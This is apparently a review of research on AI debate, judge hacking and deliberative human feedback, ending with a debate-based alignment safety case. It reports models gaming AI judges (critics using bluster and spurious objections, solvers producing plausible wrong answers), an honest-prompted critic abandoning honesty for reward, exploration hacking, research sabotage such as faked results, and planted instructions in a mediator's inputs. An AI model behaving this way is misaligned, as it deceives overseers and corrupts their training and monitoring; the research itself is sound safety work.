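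Another experiment used a format much closer to ordinary preference feedback. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. Instead, the solver hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. The judge often chose on grounds other than correctness, and the solver learned those grounds more efficiently from comparisons. This was a preliminary run without separate validation problems, so the comparison with the baseline is less reliable than the main result. Still, it suggests that showing a judge a second answer doesn't replace showing it an objection to the first. For example, if two replies both tell the employee to resign this week and differ only in warmth, a rater who compares them still won't learn about the bonus.

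### The limit on critiques

The critic in these experiments lost reward if its critique exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Its private reasoning had no length limit. In preliminary runs without a limit on critiques, they kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This would be expected if the judge rejects nearly everything, because a correct solution then receives hardly more reward than a wrong one and the solver has little to learn from.

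Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. Telling the critic to be honest didn't work. One prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions, but conceding lost reward, and the critic went from conceding often early in training to doing so rarely later. A critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way. The solver also learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers and solved the problems instead, because correct solutions were easier to defend and so earned more reward.

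However, some errors, such as an overlooked case in a proof, can't be explained within the 150-word limit. A critic of the resignation advice could mention the annual bonus in a sentence, but would need more space to compare two months' pay with the damage that two more months might do to the employee's health. A judge who reads only short critiques may therefore accept an answer with a subtle flaw.

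Choosing the word limit would also be harder without an answer key. A developer would notice a critic that won every debate, but not one that won slightly more often than it should have. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic sometimes dominated, using bold text and emphatic language, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic. They compare the role to that of a defence lawyer, who argues one side as forcefully as possible whatever the truth, and they care only about the solver's first response. But they admit that their critic fell short of this ideal, since its output also included bluster about catastrophic flaws, written in capital letters.

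### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge initially accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack every solution, and the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still six times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. This might be tolerable to a developer who wants only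 a better solver, but not to one who plans to use the verdicts as labels or to monitor the model.

Kenton and colleagues point to several differences between the experiments. Wells and colleagues used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and easier problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A critic also seldom has a real mistake to find when the problems are easy, so it would have to invent one to win. The DeepMind problems were about as hard as those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and there was still much to learn in both roles.

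This explanation is plausible, but neither group has varied these conditions one at a time. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, yet their critic still beat the judge by writing at length until they imposed a word limit. In both studies, then, a critic with enough freedom exploited a weak judge. It is less clear how much of DeepMind's better result came from the word limit and how much from the models and problems.

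### When a critic improves the verdict

A developer could test a critic before spending money on training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran such a test on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. This makes the comparison fairer than in most experiments with human judges, where the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

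The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. They also had reviewers read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer independently.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked the answer: consultancy | Judge checked the answer: debate |
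|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

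The improvement is large enough to matter for training. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for its mistake. But the first result depends partly on the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 points to 7.3. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the five pairings can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics task, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

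This seems at odds with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weaker judge benefited more from an extra round. But Kenton and colleagues weakened a fairly capable model by giving it less room to think, while the judges that gained nothing in Elasky and colleagues' study were small models. A capable model with little room to think may still be able to check one specific objection, but a small model may not follow the objection well enough to use it.

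Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit with fewer steps. They tested only the quality of the labels and did not train a model on them.

### Whether the critic needs training too

If a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of the cost of debate and perhaps some of the blustering. The two available tests gave conflicting results. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a solver trained against a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the solver and critic must learn together.

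The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in 2026 using best-of-N sampling, a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest. Choosing from more solutions imitates stronger training. They can optimise the critic the same way, by keeping the critique that lowers the solver's score the most. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as the scores rose. Adding an unoptimised critic prevented this, and optimising the critic made almost no further difference to accuracy.

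Best-of-N selects answers separately for each problem, so a model can't carry a trick from one problem to the next as it can in training. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily. When they trained on less data, gains in solving problems transferred poorly to new problems, and less well than gains in pleasing the judge. A fixed critic might handle one persuasive wrong answer but still fail once a solver has trained against it for thousands of steps. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also covered only 28 questions, and the group says the tests don't settle whether optimising the critic helps.

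### How much depends on the judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) suggests that developers should test a judge instead of relying on its size. Wang trained two very small models on school mathematics with different AI judges and no debate. When one model, with 0.5 billion parameters, trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

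The wrong answers often looked careful. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer, though a critic could have pointed out the error in one sentence.

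Wang asked whether judge hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on how far it exceeds the policy's. In one planned comparison, hacking came sooner in the pairing where the judge had the larger advantage over the policy, after about 26 steps instead of 90. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end. The results don't settle what determines how soon hacking occurs. Across model families, a judge's size was also a poor guide to how badly it would be fooled. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters came to accept between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would at first have rejected.

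These findings are tentative because they come from a single-author paper with two to four runs for each pairing. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, carried out the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Results from such small policies may also not hold for larger ones. The same caution applies to *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), in which models of 1 billion parameters trained on a more elaborate form of debate settled into useless or exploitative strategies.

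### From mathematics to advice

A developer who wanted human judgement in the loop could train the judge on human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed and Arnesen and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo, but the judge would inherit some of the biases people show when judging debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead expect people to write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. Such audits are easy in mathematics, but for open-ended tasks Brown-Cohen and Kenton can only suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth.

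The critic's incentives would also differ. A critic may have no true objection to a correct mathematical solution, but advice about resigning will always omit something, so a critic could attack every version honestly and still win. The solver might respond by asking about savings and dependants before recommending anything, which would be an improvement. It might equally learn to qualify its recommendation so heavily that no critic could object to it. Kenton and colleagues warn that when there is no objective answer, judges may find it much harder to tell a flattering or plausible argument from a sound one. Wang cites a study of such tasks by Yixin Liu and colleagues, in which models trained with judges that reasoned before deciding impressed an independent judge partly through adversarial tricks.

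None of the training runs used feedback from live users. They used fixed sets of problems with unchanging correct answers, and the judge rated correctness rather than how much it liked a reply. A chatbot company would more likely add debate verdicts to the clicks it already collects. If 10% of the reward came from debates and the rest from thumbs-up ratings, the flattering reply to the employee could still earn the higher reward, and we can't tell from these experiments how large the debate share would have to be to prevent that.

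## Studies of personal reflection and group deliberation as feedback

People can also deliberate without an AI debate, by examining their own reasons or arguing with each other, and a developer can then train a model on their conclusions.

### A reward function built from one person's reasons

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, worked with one person at a time. They asked 21 participants what it would mean for a simulated farm worker to behave respectfully. The worker moves around a small grid of apples and garbage in which four workers each own an orchard, and it earns a reward for picking apples but none for collecting garbage. One participant might think that respect means staying in your own orchard. Another might forgive a trespasser who clears up the garbage first. The dialogue went as follows:

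1. The system sorts recordings of the worker's behaviour into clusters and shows the participant a typical recording from each.
2. The participant decides whether each one is respectful and explains why.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others. The participant explains which of them matter.
4. A participant who has changed their mind goes back and judges the first recordings again.
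5. The system picks a new recording that it finds hard to classify and asks for another judgement and explanation.

To choose the recording in step 5, the system calculates its uncertainty,

$$U = 1 - \left|\,p(\text{respectful}) - p(\text{disrespectful})\,\right|$$

If it gives the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, *U* is 0.9, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. It queries the first recording because the answer will be more informative.

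The language model then reads the whole conversation along with a new recording and gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise, so there is no separate reward model to train. Blair and colleagues compared this with a version that collected judgements and explanations but left out the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on participants' labels. They repeated the experiment with nine people and a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger.

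| Source of the reward | Farm worker: balanced accuracy | Self-driving car: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from that person | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy averages the scores on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The evidence that the dialogue did better than explanations alone is fairly strong in the farm study (95% interval 5 to 13 points) and much weaker in the car study (4 to 27 points).

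Whether the dialogue was worth the time depended on the task. In the farm study, it took about 16 minutes and produced better predictions than labelling 30 recordings, which would have taken about eight. In the car study, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes and predicted people's choices far better than an 18-minute dialogue did. Blair and colleagues think that reflection is most useful when people's values differ and examples are scarce, and participants disagreed more about respect than about cars. But this can't explain why networks trained on a single person's labels did so well with the cars. Perhaps the car task was easier because those networks received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers.

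The dialogue may also have succeeded partly because the system influenced the labels it had to predict. Participants labelled the test examples after talking to the system, and the suggestions in step 3 led several of them to revise what they meant by respect. Blair and colleagues tested the reward functions but did not train a farm worker with them, so it remains unclear whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward functions' errors.

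### Reflecting alone or with an AI that asks questions

A larger trial separated reflection from the influence of other people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. The 1,173 people who completed the trial first spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote a statement in response to questions about what they believed, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. The third group discussed the same topics with a chatbot instructed to ask questions and stay neutral. Everyone then joined a three-person discussion.

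After the conversation with the chatbot, 30.1% of people changed their position on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The video group changed their positions even though they had learned nothing about the policy in between. Without that group, a developer might have credited reflection with changes that would have happened anyway, as they did in the repeated ratings described earlier.

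By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their first answers, by 0.73 to 0.79 points on average. Talking to the chatbot seems to have made some of the change happen earlier. If so, a developer might get part of the effect of a group discussion from a few minutes of one person's time, although the trial measured opinions about policy, not ratings of AI answers.

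Writing alone left people with more extreme positions than the video did, even though they now felt they understood the policy less well. The difference was small (0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.041, uncorrected for multiple tests), but it fits the theory that people who reason alone mostly collect arguments for what they already think. The unhappy employee who rereads the chatbot's advice and asks herself whether she agrees may just become more certain.

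The conversation with the chatbot also improved the later discussions. About 62% of the groups whose members had talked with it scored above the median group in the video condition on an index of how well people justified their views and responded to others. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had started out on opposing sides. The same language model conducted the reflective conversations and scored the discussions, so its scores may be biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model's and against human coding of 108 messages, but even accurate scores wouldn't show that the groups reached better judgements.

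### Workers who argue before they label

To find out whether arguing makes judgements more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. Crowdsourcing researchers have asked people whether a given sentence implies that a person has lived in a particular place. The official rules for answering this simple-looking question are intricate. For example, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but a city official doesn't automatically count as having lived in the city.

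In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers for an answer, had some of them write a justification, and showed it to workers who had answered differently, who could then change their answer. Individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78%. For the same money, the complete procedure reached 84%, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. The experiments on AI debate lacked this comparison with extra quick answers. Most workers made the same mistakes on these questions, so paying for more votes didn't help much, but one worker who had understood the rule could persuade the others.

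In an early prototype by Drapeau and colleagues, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a right answer as good arguments persuaded to correct a wrong one. They largely solved this by keeping only workers whose own justifications reached a certain level of complexity on a readability test. They also tried showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered, which is closer to an AI debate, but found no improvement in their first tests.

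In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced the single written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. They also reran MicroTalk's procedure with workers who had passed the same training.

| Procedure | Gain in individual accuracy | Time per discussion or reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| One written counterargument | 6.8 points | 13.6 seconds |
| Live discussion in pairs | 16.7 points | 225.3 seconds |

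Discussion more than doubled the gain but took over 16 times as long, partly because workers had to wait for each other to reply. Discussion worked even better on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, raising accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people took part and they answered seven puzzles. Chen and colleagues also tested whether workers remembered what they had learned. On new questions answered alone, workers who had discussed the sentences scored 73.9%, compared with 66.7% for those who had not argued at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

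These conditions favoured argument, because every question had a correct answer under written rules, and workers cited a rule by name in 70% of discussions. Two raters who disagree about how bluntly to advise the unhappy employee have no such rule to cite. Chen and colleagues doubt that argument is worth the cost for ordinary training data. They suggest that a developer may do better to collect a larger number of noisy labels and save discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

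### Disagreements that discussion leaves open

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, allowed for the possibility that disagreement is not a mistake to correct, as both earlier procedures had assumed. They put workers in groups of three with one dissenter and had them discuss the same sentences about where people had lived, as well as a more subjective task, deciding whether a text was sarcastic. After two rounds of discussion, each worker could choose either label or a third option, "irresolvable". Workers also gave the source of the disagreement, such as missing context, a vague definition or personal taste. Whether a group settled a case depended on why and how sharply its members had disagreed, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

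Those reasons would help a developer. If raters disagree because the prompt leaves out whether the employee has savings, the model should probably ask the user. If the instructions define "helpful" vaguely, the developer can rewrite them. And if the case is a matter of taste, the reward model could learn that each answer has a 0.5 probability of being preferred, instead of treating one rater's choice as correct.

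Direct comparisons of individual and discussed ratings of AI answers are hard to find, but a related exercise gives some idea of which disagreements discussion can resolve. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three annotators rated how demanding test questions were, then discussed every item on which their ratings differed by two points or more until they agreed. Some differences arose because an annotator had misread a word or lacked the expertise for a hard question, and discussion can correct both problems. Other differences reflected the annotators' cultures, and a single agreed rating hides them. In a few cases the annotators couldn't explain their own ratings afterwards, possibly because they had been tired.

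### Conformity, dominant speakers and polarisation

People may also agree because they want to fit in. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators who labelled sentences for prejudice against disabled and autistic people, first alone and then together. By their third solo round, half of them had marked some sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. In the group session, they marked these as explicitly anti-autistic and stopped using the middle category. They were also less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and labelled such sentences "unrelated" instead. This was a single session, and the annotators may have agreed on a clearer definition. But if they were avoiding an awkward label, training on the group's answers would teach a model a cruder distinction than half of them had drawn alone.

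Pressure to agree can also make people feel surer than they should. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Nemeth in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and reported more confidence in the result. In the experiments described earlier, people who discussed an AI debate also became more confident but no more accurate. Schaekermann and colleagues address this by having members record their final answers without seeing one another's, and by letting them declare a case irresolvable. A developer who uses this design gets three private judgements made after discussion instead of one collective judgement, and can see whether the dissenter was persuaded.

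The evidence on dominant speakers is more indirect. In Li and colleagues' trial, writing alone mainly improved the contributions of people who were already among the best speakers, whereas talking with the chatbot raised scores across the whole range. Preparing with a chatbot might therefore make it harder for a few fluent people to control the discussion. The Delphi method, a much older approach to the problem, keeps participants anonymous and never has them address one another directly. They revise their estimates after reading a facilitator's summary. Schaekermann and colleagues kept participants anonymous but let them discuss with one another. They gave workers pseudonyms, used text so that tone of voice gave nobody an advantage, and required every member to comment in each round.

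Discussion can also push people apart. A study by Kiesler and Sproull, cited by Schaekermann and colleagues, found that time limits reduced the number of arguments and tended to polarise discussions. In Li and colleagues' short text chats, by contrast, the gap between the two most extreme members of a group narrowed by 0.37 points on the seven-point scale among people who had watched the video, and by 0.56 among those who had talked to the chatbot. Most of these groups had members on both sides by design, which probably helped. A narrower gap does not prove that judgement improved, since a group can also converge on an extreme or mistaken view.

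### Deliberative polls and AI-written group statements

Small groups of annotators can't represent a whole country, so companies have tried larger exercises. In October 2023, Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team held a forum on how chatbots should behave. It was a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of people answers questions, receives briefing material, discusses the issues in moderated groups and then answers again. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. They attended two online sessions. According to Democracy Technologies, these covered how chatbots should give guidance and advice, and how they should interact with people.

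The best-known result is a modest one. NBC News, in *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, reported that 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought beforehand that AI had a positive impact, and 54.4% thought so afterwards. That is a net change of about 18 people. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, so the report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also tracks a control group that did not deliberate, and compares the changes:

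$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{participants}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

If opinion in the control group had risen by 2 points over the same weeks, for example, the forum would account for only 2.6 of the 4.6 points.

A control group can't rule out the influence of whoever prepares the briefing material. The Behavioural Insights Team says that Meta, which sells AI products, sponsored the forum. This does not show that the briefing was slanted, but the result would be more convincing if an independent group controlled the briefing and the moderators. The forum also produced only opinions about general proposals. Somebody would have to turn these into instructions for annotators or principles for a grading model before they could affect training.

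Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system called the Habermas Machine to write statements that members of a group would endorse. Each member writes an opinion on a question, and the machine drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system shows the group the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticise that draft in writing, and the machine revises it. The members never talk directly and influence one another only through these texts.

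In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. This is good evidence that an AI system can summarise a group's views to its members' satisfaction, but weaker evidence that the members judged the question well, because a statement may please everybody by leaving out what they disagree about. For example, six people might all endorse the rule that a chatbot should "support users while considering their circumstances" and still disagree about what it should tell the employee.

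A mediator of this kind also has much influence over the result, since it chooses the words that represent the group. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether a participant could exploit this by planting instructions in a contribution, and found that the success of these attacks depended on the balance of opinion and the rhetorical strategy used. Members can notice distortion during the round of criticism, and publishing the original opinions next to the final statement would let outsiders check for it too.

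### From public votes to a trained model

One project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), did use public input to train a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI judge uses the same list to choose between answers. In this project, members of the public supplied the list.

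In Collective Constitutional AI, about a thousand Americans used an online platform to vote on short statements about how an AI system should behave. They could add their own statements but could not reply to anyone else's, so they did not discuss them. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then selected statements based on the votes, grouped them by hand and rewrote them as principles. Four of the researchers did this together, so a small group edited the participants' words before they were used to train the model. The researchers then trained one model on this public constitution and another on a constitution written by Anthropic.

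The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it more often reframed the issue positively where the other model refused to answer. So public input can shape a working model without making it less capable. The experiment did not show which principle caused which difference. *C3AI* noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

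*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises another objection, that the process amounts to majority rule, because the principles most participants choose then govern the model for everyone. Discussion might soften this by letting a minority explain its reasons before the vote. But it might also lead the minority to give way, as the annotators' experience with the middle category suggests. A developer would therefore want to record votes before and after the discussion.

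### Changing whose ratings count

Quick feedback also comes from an unusually young group of people. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, over three-quarters of whom were aged 18 to 34. Recruiting partly through technology forums may have exaggerated this skew. The researchers also point out that ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourage brief comments from individuals and discourage discussion among users.

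Those are separate problems, and Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tackle only the skew. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, usually with quotas so that the result resembles the population. Sana and colleagues applied it to PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings in which some people's scores for similar exchanges differed widely. Their lottery selects panels of 145 raters who match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. In the Hard Panel method, they draw one panel and train only on its members' ratings. The Soft Panel method uses everybody's ratings but weights them:

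$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

Here *L_i* is the average training loss on rater *i*'s comparisons, *π_i* is the probability that the lottery selects that rater, and *k* is the panel size. Suppose retired people are scarce among the raters, so a retired rater appears in 80% of possible panels and a student in 10%. The retired rater's preferences then count eight times as much as the student's. Because each person's loss is averaged first, rating 200 answers instead of 20 gives a person no extra weight. The weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw, and it uses every rater's data.

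Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on these data, and tested how well the models' answers fitted the 75-clause constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI project. Models trained on the Hard Panel ranked first, and Soft Panel models ranked above those trained on unweighted ratings. The differences were larger in larger models. This suggests that who gives the ratings has a measurable effect, even when the training method stays the same.

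But the panel may include people who aren't American, because the researchers drew it from PRISM's whole international pool and a rater from another country could fill an American quota. Quotas also correct only for recorded traits, and a retired person who volunteers to rate chatbots may differ from one who would never do so. The ratings are also as hasty as before. The researchers treated any difference between two scores as a preference, even a single point out of 100, though they acknowledge that small gaps may be noise. If most people initially approve of the "hand in your notice" answer, a perfectly representative panel will approve of it too. Researchers could instead choose people by lottery for a discussion, which would change both who judges and how they judge.

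### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies trained one model on deliberated labels and another on quick labels for the same answers. Collective Constitutional AI compared two sets of written principles, one of which the public wrote by voting. The sortition experiment compared different selections of quick ratings. MicroTalk and Cicero measured the accuracy of labels but did not train models on them, and the reflective dialogues ended with a reward function. A direct comparison may exist elsewhere. In 2023, Konya, Turan and colleagues called the use of deliberation for aligning AI "remarkably nascent" in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, and the later studies have not made this comparison.

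The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people to rate a set of chatbot answers immediately, randomly assign half of the raters to discuss them, and have everyone rate them again in private. The second ratings from the non-discussing group would show how much opinions change without discussion. The researchers could then train identical models on each set of labels and test them on something neither group of raters had decided, such as factual accuracy or what users thought of the advice a month later. They would also need to compare models whose labels took the same total time to collect. At the speeds in Cicero, an hour of labelling time allows 16 discussions or about 265 brief reconsiderations, so the discussed labels would have to be much better, or better in ways that extra quick labels can't match.

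## Theory of combining debate with continual training

No published experiment has continually trained a chatbot on debate verdicts while people were using it. Theorists have instead worked out what would have to be true for such training to be safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the most explicit attempt. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

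The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Developers send it a question. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The argument that this is safe has four claims:

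1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share from growing much.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, so their argument does not cover advice to the unhappy employee. A chatbot developer who wanted to rely on debate would still have to defend something like each of these claims.

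### Playing well and answering correctly

Buhl and colleagues use "well" to mean that the two debaters are close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do noticeably better with any other policy. Diminishing returns from training show that the debaters have settled, but not that they have settled near such an equilibrium. For instance, accuracy in DeepMind's debate runs levelled off below what the same model achieved with an answer key, and nobody knows whether the debaters had reached the best strategies available to them.

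A capable model might also hold back on purpose. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so a critic that never raised its best objections would never learn to use them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The first claim therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater loses little reward, it probably wasn't avoiding stronger strategies. Another is to sample many responses from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns. Both tests measure missing reward, so nobody has to define or detect bad intentions. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to obtain robust guarantees, and call this a major gap. A guarantee would also help little if the judge were poor, because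 a model that explored thoroughly would find more ways to fool the judge.

The second claim is based on a comparison between debate and an ideal but impractical procedure, which would follow every possible line of argument and counterargument to its end and have a judge decide each one. If every statement allowed three replies and a debate lasted ten turns, there would be 59,049 lines. A real debate follows only one, and the hope is that strong debaters choose it well enough to reach the same result as the full procedure.

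The ideal procedure must also give true answers, which requires good human input. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Since a model would imitate human judges in most debates, the developer has to show both that the human judges don't make large systematic errors and that the model imitates them faithfully. Trial debates about mathematics could test the human judges, though someone who judges proofs well may judge experiments badly.

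Debate would have some problems even with good judges. An experienced researcher's hunch may be right but hard to defend step by step. A dishonest debater could use one word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice.

### Error drift and low stakes

A system that answers correctly at the end of training may get worse in use. Its new tasks may differ from those in training, or it may have behaved well only because it was being trained. The third claim relies on continued training to prevent this. Debaters argue over every answer and action. The developer uses the verdicts as online preference feedback, in place of clicks, and retrains the model on them at regular intervals.

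Buhl and colleagues consider this claim fairly straightforward, but it depends on the second claim. Retraining corrects only the errors that judges' verdicts expose. If judges consistently reward a particular mistake, frequent updates will preserve it or make it more common, as happened when DeepMind's solver trained without a critic.

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The sketch expresses the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, as

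$$O\left(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\right)$$

where *T* is the number of decisions, *k* is the delay before retraining, *ρ* is the most that a single decision can cost, and *ε′* is the error rate that debate training achieves. The first term covers losses while the system adapts. Four times as many decisions only double it. The second covers the errors that remain, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Both terms contain *ρ*, so retraining more often can't compensate for a single mistake of unlimited cost. The *O* hides constant factors, so the formula describes how losses grow and doesn't predict their size.

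Suppose a system makes 100 independent decisions with a 1% error rate. It will make one mistake on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If a mistake means a faulty chart that costs £50 to redo, the expected bill for all 100 decisions is £50, and the correction can help prevent the next error. If any mistake would destroy the company, the same error rate gives a 63% chance of ruin, and retraining afterwards can't help. To bring that chance below 1%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

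Sabotage might need many bad actions rather than one. Suppose the research agent takes 500 actions on a task and needs 20 bad ones to produce a convincing fake result. At a 1% error rate it would take five bad actions on average, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in a million if errors were independent. But errors might be concentrated in a few tasks. An agent could behave perfectly on 95 tasks and sabotage another five with 20 bad actions each, and its overall error rate would be only 0.2%. Buhl and colleagues add a further check, in which a version of the model debates the finished paper several times and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. They also require that separate runs can't coordinate, which is why the datacentre is reset.

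The employee's chatbot fits these conditions badly. If it gives a million people advice about resigning and 1% of the advice is seriously wrong, 10,000 people may leave jobs they should have kept. Retraining will improve the advice for later users, but it won't get those jobs back.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. Industries with long experience of safety cases use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Continued training partly addresses this criticism, but it begins only after developers have made the main design decisions.

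### How much of a debate the judge must read

If debaters argue over every answer, judging could take a lot of time. To measure the minimum a judge must do, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question's input and the debate transcript, to be sure of reaching the correct yes-or-no answer.

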